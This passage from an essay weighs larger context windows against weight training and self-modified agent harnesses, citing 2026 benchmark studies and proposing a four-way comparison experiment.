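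Developers can lengthen the window by training on longer inputs, but the computation needed for attention soon becomes a problem. Sparse attention reduces it by comparing each token with only a selection of earlier ones. At 2,000 comparisons per token, a million-token input needs two billion comparisons, plus the work of making the selection. Other designs compress everything read so far into a state of fixed size, so the work grows only in proportion to the input's length. However, sparse attention can skip the passage that matters, as a retrieval system can, and a fixed-size state, like a summary, can hold only a limited amount of information.

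Longer windows have the clearest advantage when nobody knows how to divide the material. A five-million-token window would hold all 50 files in the contracts example at once. The model might still miss the link between a definition and a distant clause, but nobody would have to plan which files it reads together.

Models can already handle some tasks well with very long inputs. Claude Opus 4.8 made few errors in the web-address test when it had the full list in its window, but that was a lookup task, so the result is weak evidence of how well it can combine many pieces of information.

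A larger window also seems to help less once the model has enough context. In EvoMemBench, a model without memory did much better with 64,000 tokens than with 16,000, but did not improve with 128,000. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, reports a similar view among software developers at an industry retreat, that models with larger windows don't necessarily focus on the right parts of the context. One attendee keeps the file of standing instructions under 200 lines, though this limit is a working practice and not a measured threshold.

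A ten-million-token window would make external state unnecessary for many ordinary tasks. But the first Fermat project's output was 600 times as large as that, so the largest jobs would still need a harness to select what each call receives.

### Writing experience into the weights

An agent's successful runs can also serve as training examples. A common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and leaves the original weights unchanged. Once the model has learned a behavior this way, the instruction for it no longer takes up space in the context window.

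In *Harness-Zero*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained the effects of a harness into a model and then removed the harness. They first evolved harnesses for spreadsheet work, simulated apps and a chemistry task. Qwen3.5-9B then worked in a minimal harness with only a command line, while a second agent used guidance from the evolved harness to review each step before it ran and correct it if needed. The researchers trained Qwen on the corrected runs.

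On separate test tasks, Qwen averaged 23.3% in the minimal harness and 41.7% in the evolved ones. After training, it averaged 44.3% in the minimal harness alone and used 27% to 86% fewer tokens per task. This strongly supports the objection, since Qwen kept the gain without the evolved harnesses. But those harnesses played a large part in the training. In a controlled comparison, training on reviewed runs produced a score of 30%, while training on other examples, including runs by a stronger model, produced 3% to 15%.

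Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, tested harness changes and training separately and together. Their tasks came from DeepPlanning, a benchmark where an agent plans multi-day trips and a program checks the plans. The table shows scores from 0 to 1 on 72 tasks held out from both the harness edits and the training, using the better of two adapters for each model.

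| Model | Neither | Evolved harness | Trained weights | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.164 | 0.297 | 0.290 | 0.379 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.323 | 0.442 | 0.454 | 0.449 |

For the smaller model, the gains from the two methods added up. For the larger one, either method alone was enough, since the remaining differences were below 0.035, which Tian and colleagues treat as noise. The training examples again came from runs in the evolved harness. A control adapter for the 9B model, trained on the same runs with the answers shuffled, scored 0.227 below the untrained model. The benefit therefore came from what the runs contained.

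Harness changes and training also fixed different faults. With the evolved harness, the 4B model delivered a plan in 90% of runs, up from 55%. The 9B model nearly always delivered a plan, and training it cut the share of runs that failed only because of a poor plan from 28% to 5%.

A second experiment, on web navigation, is more relevant to the context limit. Harness evolution raised Qwen3.5-9B's score on 117 test tasks from 0.256 to 0.344. Most of the gain on the development tasks came from one edit, which kept the last two full web pages in the context instead of one. Training on successful runs produced no measurable gain in either harness. Tian and colleagues conclude that training can build the gains from edits that change what the model writes into the model itself, but that gains from changing what it sees still depend on the harness.

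That conclusion is plausible, because weights can't supply the contents of a page the model has never read. But the experiment is weaker evidence for it than it looks. The adapters didn't help even when the model could see both pages, so the training may have failed on these tasks.

An agent that needs private or changing facts, such as a customer's latest email or this morning's stock levels, has to receive them in some call. Even if a company retrained its model every night, the model would lack whatever changed during the day. Removing one customer's details from the weights would also be much harder than deleting a file.

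Many users can't retrain the model. Someone who pays for access to a closed model can edit a notes file or a compaction rule today, but has to wait for the provider to change the weights.

### What stronger models make unnecessary

In *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* (2026), the AI researcher Lilian Weng expects models to eventually absorb many harness improvements, but she expects the interface to outside context and tools to remain. She compares this to prompt engineering. Special wordings mattered less as models got better at following instructions, but people still had to specify their goals, constraints and context, and how to evaluate the result.

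Weng argues that context management, currently a job for the harness, "will and should become a core part of intelligence", much as people manage their own memories. A model might learn when to save a note or discard an old result, but the note itself would still be stored in a file. This would make many hand-written and self-written rules obsolete without removing the need for external state.

Claude Fable 5 fits this prediction well, because it needed less help with playing games than earlier Claude models but made better use of external memory. According to Anthropic, earlier models struggled with the game Pokémon FireRed even with extra tools, while Fable 5 finished it in a minimal harness using only screenshots. In the card game Slay the Spire, access to files for saving notes improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. Both results come from the model's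 developer, and each involves a single game.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes guidance that prompts and skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable, and that developers should consider removing them. An agent that edits its own harness would need to delete old rules that get in the way as well as add new ones.

How much a strong model gains from an evolved harness depends on the task. In tests by Ye and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.4% on AppWorld in the minimal harness, which left little room to improve, and 94.6% in an evolved one. On the chemistry task, the evolved harness raised its score from 50% to 66%. In the Gemini experiments on Terminal-Bench, the benefit of fresh optimization did not shrink steadily as the models got stronger.

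### Changing the harness and the weights together

*HarnessX* (Chen, Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can use the same runs to edit the harness and train the model. Claude Opus 4.6 condenses the records of each round, plans changes, writes candidate harnesses and criticises them. A fixed program then rejects any candidate that fails its checks, including a check on tasks that an earlier harness solved.

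With the weights fixed, the average gain was 14.5 percentage points across five benchmarks and three task models. This gain is measured from the initial score to the best round, on the same tasks that guided the edits, so it leaves out any later decline. For example, GPT-5.4 started at 73.8% on GAIA, a test of research questions, and ended at 49.5%, but this run counts as no change in the average because its best score was also 73.8%. Keeping several harnesses and sending each task to the most suitable one avoided the decline and reached 87.4%. In the RRSI comparison, which used separate tasks, HarnessX's gain did not carry over to other kinds of work.

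To train the model, HarnessX groups runs of the same task from different versions of the harness. It compares each run's reward, r, with the group's average, μ, and standard deviation, σ:

advantage = (r − μ) / σ

Training makes the model more likely to repeat the steps it took in runs with a positive advantage. If a new harness version leads the model to a strategy that works, the model can learn that strategy for later use.

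The reported further gain of 4.7 points comes from only two benchmarks and one small model, Qwen3.5-9B. The best score rose from 37.4% to 41.7% on GAIA and from 49.0% to 54.0% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, which is four or five more tasks on each. In the last round, the average advantage was 3.7 points. The 4.7 and 14.5 figures have different baselines, although TechTalks, in *How self-improving harnesses are rewriting the agent engineering playbook*, presents the first as an addition to the second. The experiment included no run with training alone, so it can't separate the value of training from that of combining it with harness changes.

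*SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat et al., 2026) makes a stronger claim for training. It argues that harness edits mostly improve "software-engineering hygiene", such as reading outputs correctly and retrying failed calls, and rarely add reasoning about the subject. In its system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviews the runs of a weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, and chooses whether to edit that model's harness or train its weights. In all three experiments, Sonnet edited the harness until progress stalled and then switched to training.

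| Task | Initial harness | Best with harness edits | After weight training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying criminal charges in Chinese cases (accuracy) | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Speeding up a GPU program (microseconds, lower is better) | About 14,300 | 12,483 | 1,017 |
| Cleaning up gene-activity data (score, higher is better) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

The GPU result best supports their argument, because harness edits barely helped and training made the program about 12 times faster. The other two results are less convincing. On the legal task, the harness edits had already produced a working text classifier, which is more than hygiene. The training also ran its scripts on the test cases, so 70.1% may overstate how well the system would handle new cases.

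On the gene data, the trained model's improvement was two lines of code that rounded the results to whole numbers and removed negative values. A harness can easily contain an instruction to round the results, so the search missed a possible edit. Hebbar and colleagues instead present the improvement as knowledge that harness edits could not reach.

None of the three experiments trained the weights without first improving the harness. Training also came last each time, so some of its gain could be due to the extra attempts. Weng calls the evidence provisional, partly because the baselines were weak and the model choosing the changes was much stronger than the one doing the tasks.

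*HarnessForge* (2026) finds a different balance between harness changes and model training by turning off each in turn. After three rounds, scores were 6.15% lower on ToolHop and 5.00% lower on SearchQA without harness changes, and 2.56% and 3.00% lower without model training. Which method matters more therefore seems to depend on the task and on how well the researchers carried out each one.

Training can also make an agent better at editing its harness. *Evo²* (2026) trains the model that proposes changes, using the results of its earlier edits, and keeps the task model fixed. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model both to edit its harness and to solve the tasks. If such training works on long inputs, it would strengthen self-modification instead of replacing it.

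### A four-way comparison

Tian and colleagues' experiment comes closest to separating these views, but it did not include a larger window, and another model, Kimi K3, proposed the harness edits. In a fuller test, researchers could limit an open model with a million-token window to 100,000 tokens in a simple harness, then compare four changes on the same tasks.

| Change | Window | Weights | Harness |
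|---|---|---|---|
| Larger window | 1 million tokens | Original | Simple |
| Further training | 100,000 tokens | Trained | Simple |
| Hand-made harness | 100,000 tokens | Original | Written by engineers |
| Self-modified harness | 100,000 tokens | Original | Edited by the same model |

Lifting an artificial context limit has the advantage of leaving the model unchanged. In a comparison, each method should get the same total budget, covering training, engineers' work and trying out edits. The training examples should come from the simple harness, because otherwise part of the gain from training would be due to harness design.

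The tasks should have short and long versions, and they should include some where many items interact, some that repeat a familiar procedure, and some where facts change during the run. If the objection is right, the larger window should do best where items interact, and training should do best on familiar procedures. A self-modified harness should do best where the agent has to keep finding new information. It also has to beat the hand-made harness to pass the authorship test. Repeating the comparison with the next generation of models would show whether the self-modified harness's advantage was temporary.

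A large laboratory could afford such a test. Suppose each long run costs $20 and two versions get different results on a fifth of the tasks. Then 400 tasks would be enough to confirm a measured gain of about five points for any of the four changes over the starting system. Running all five systems once on every task would cost $40,000, not counting any training or search for edits.
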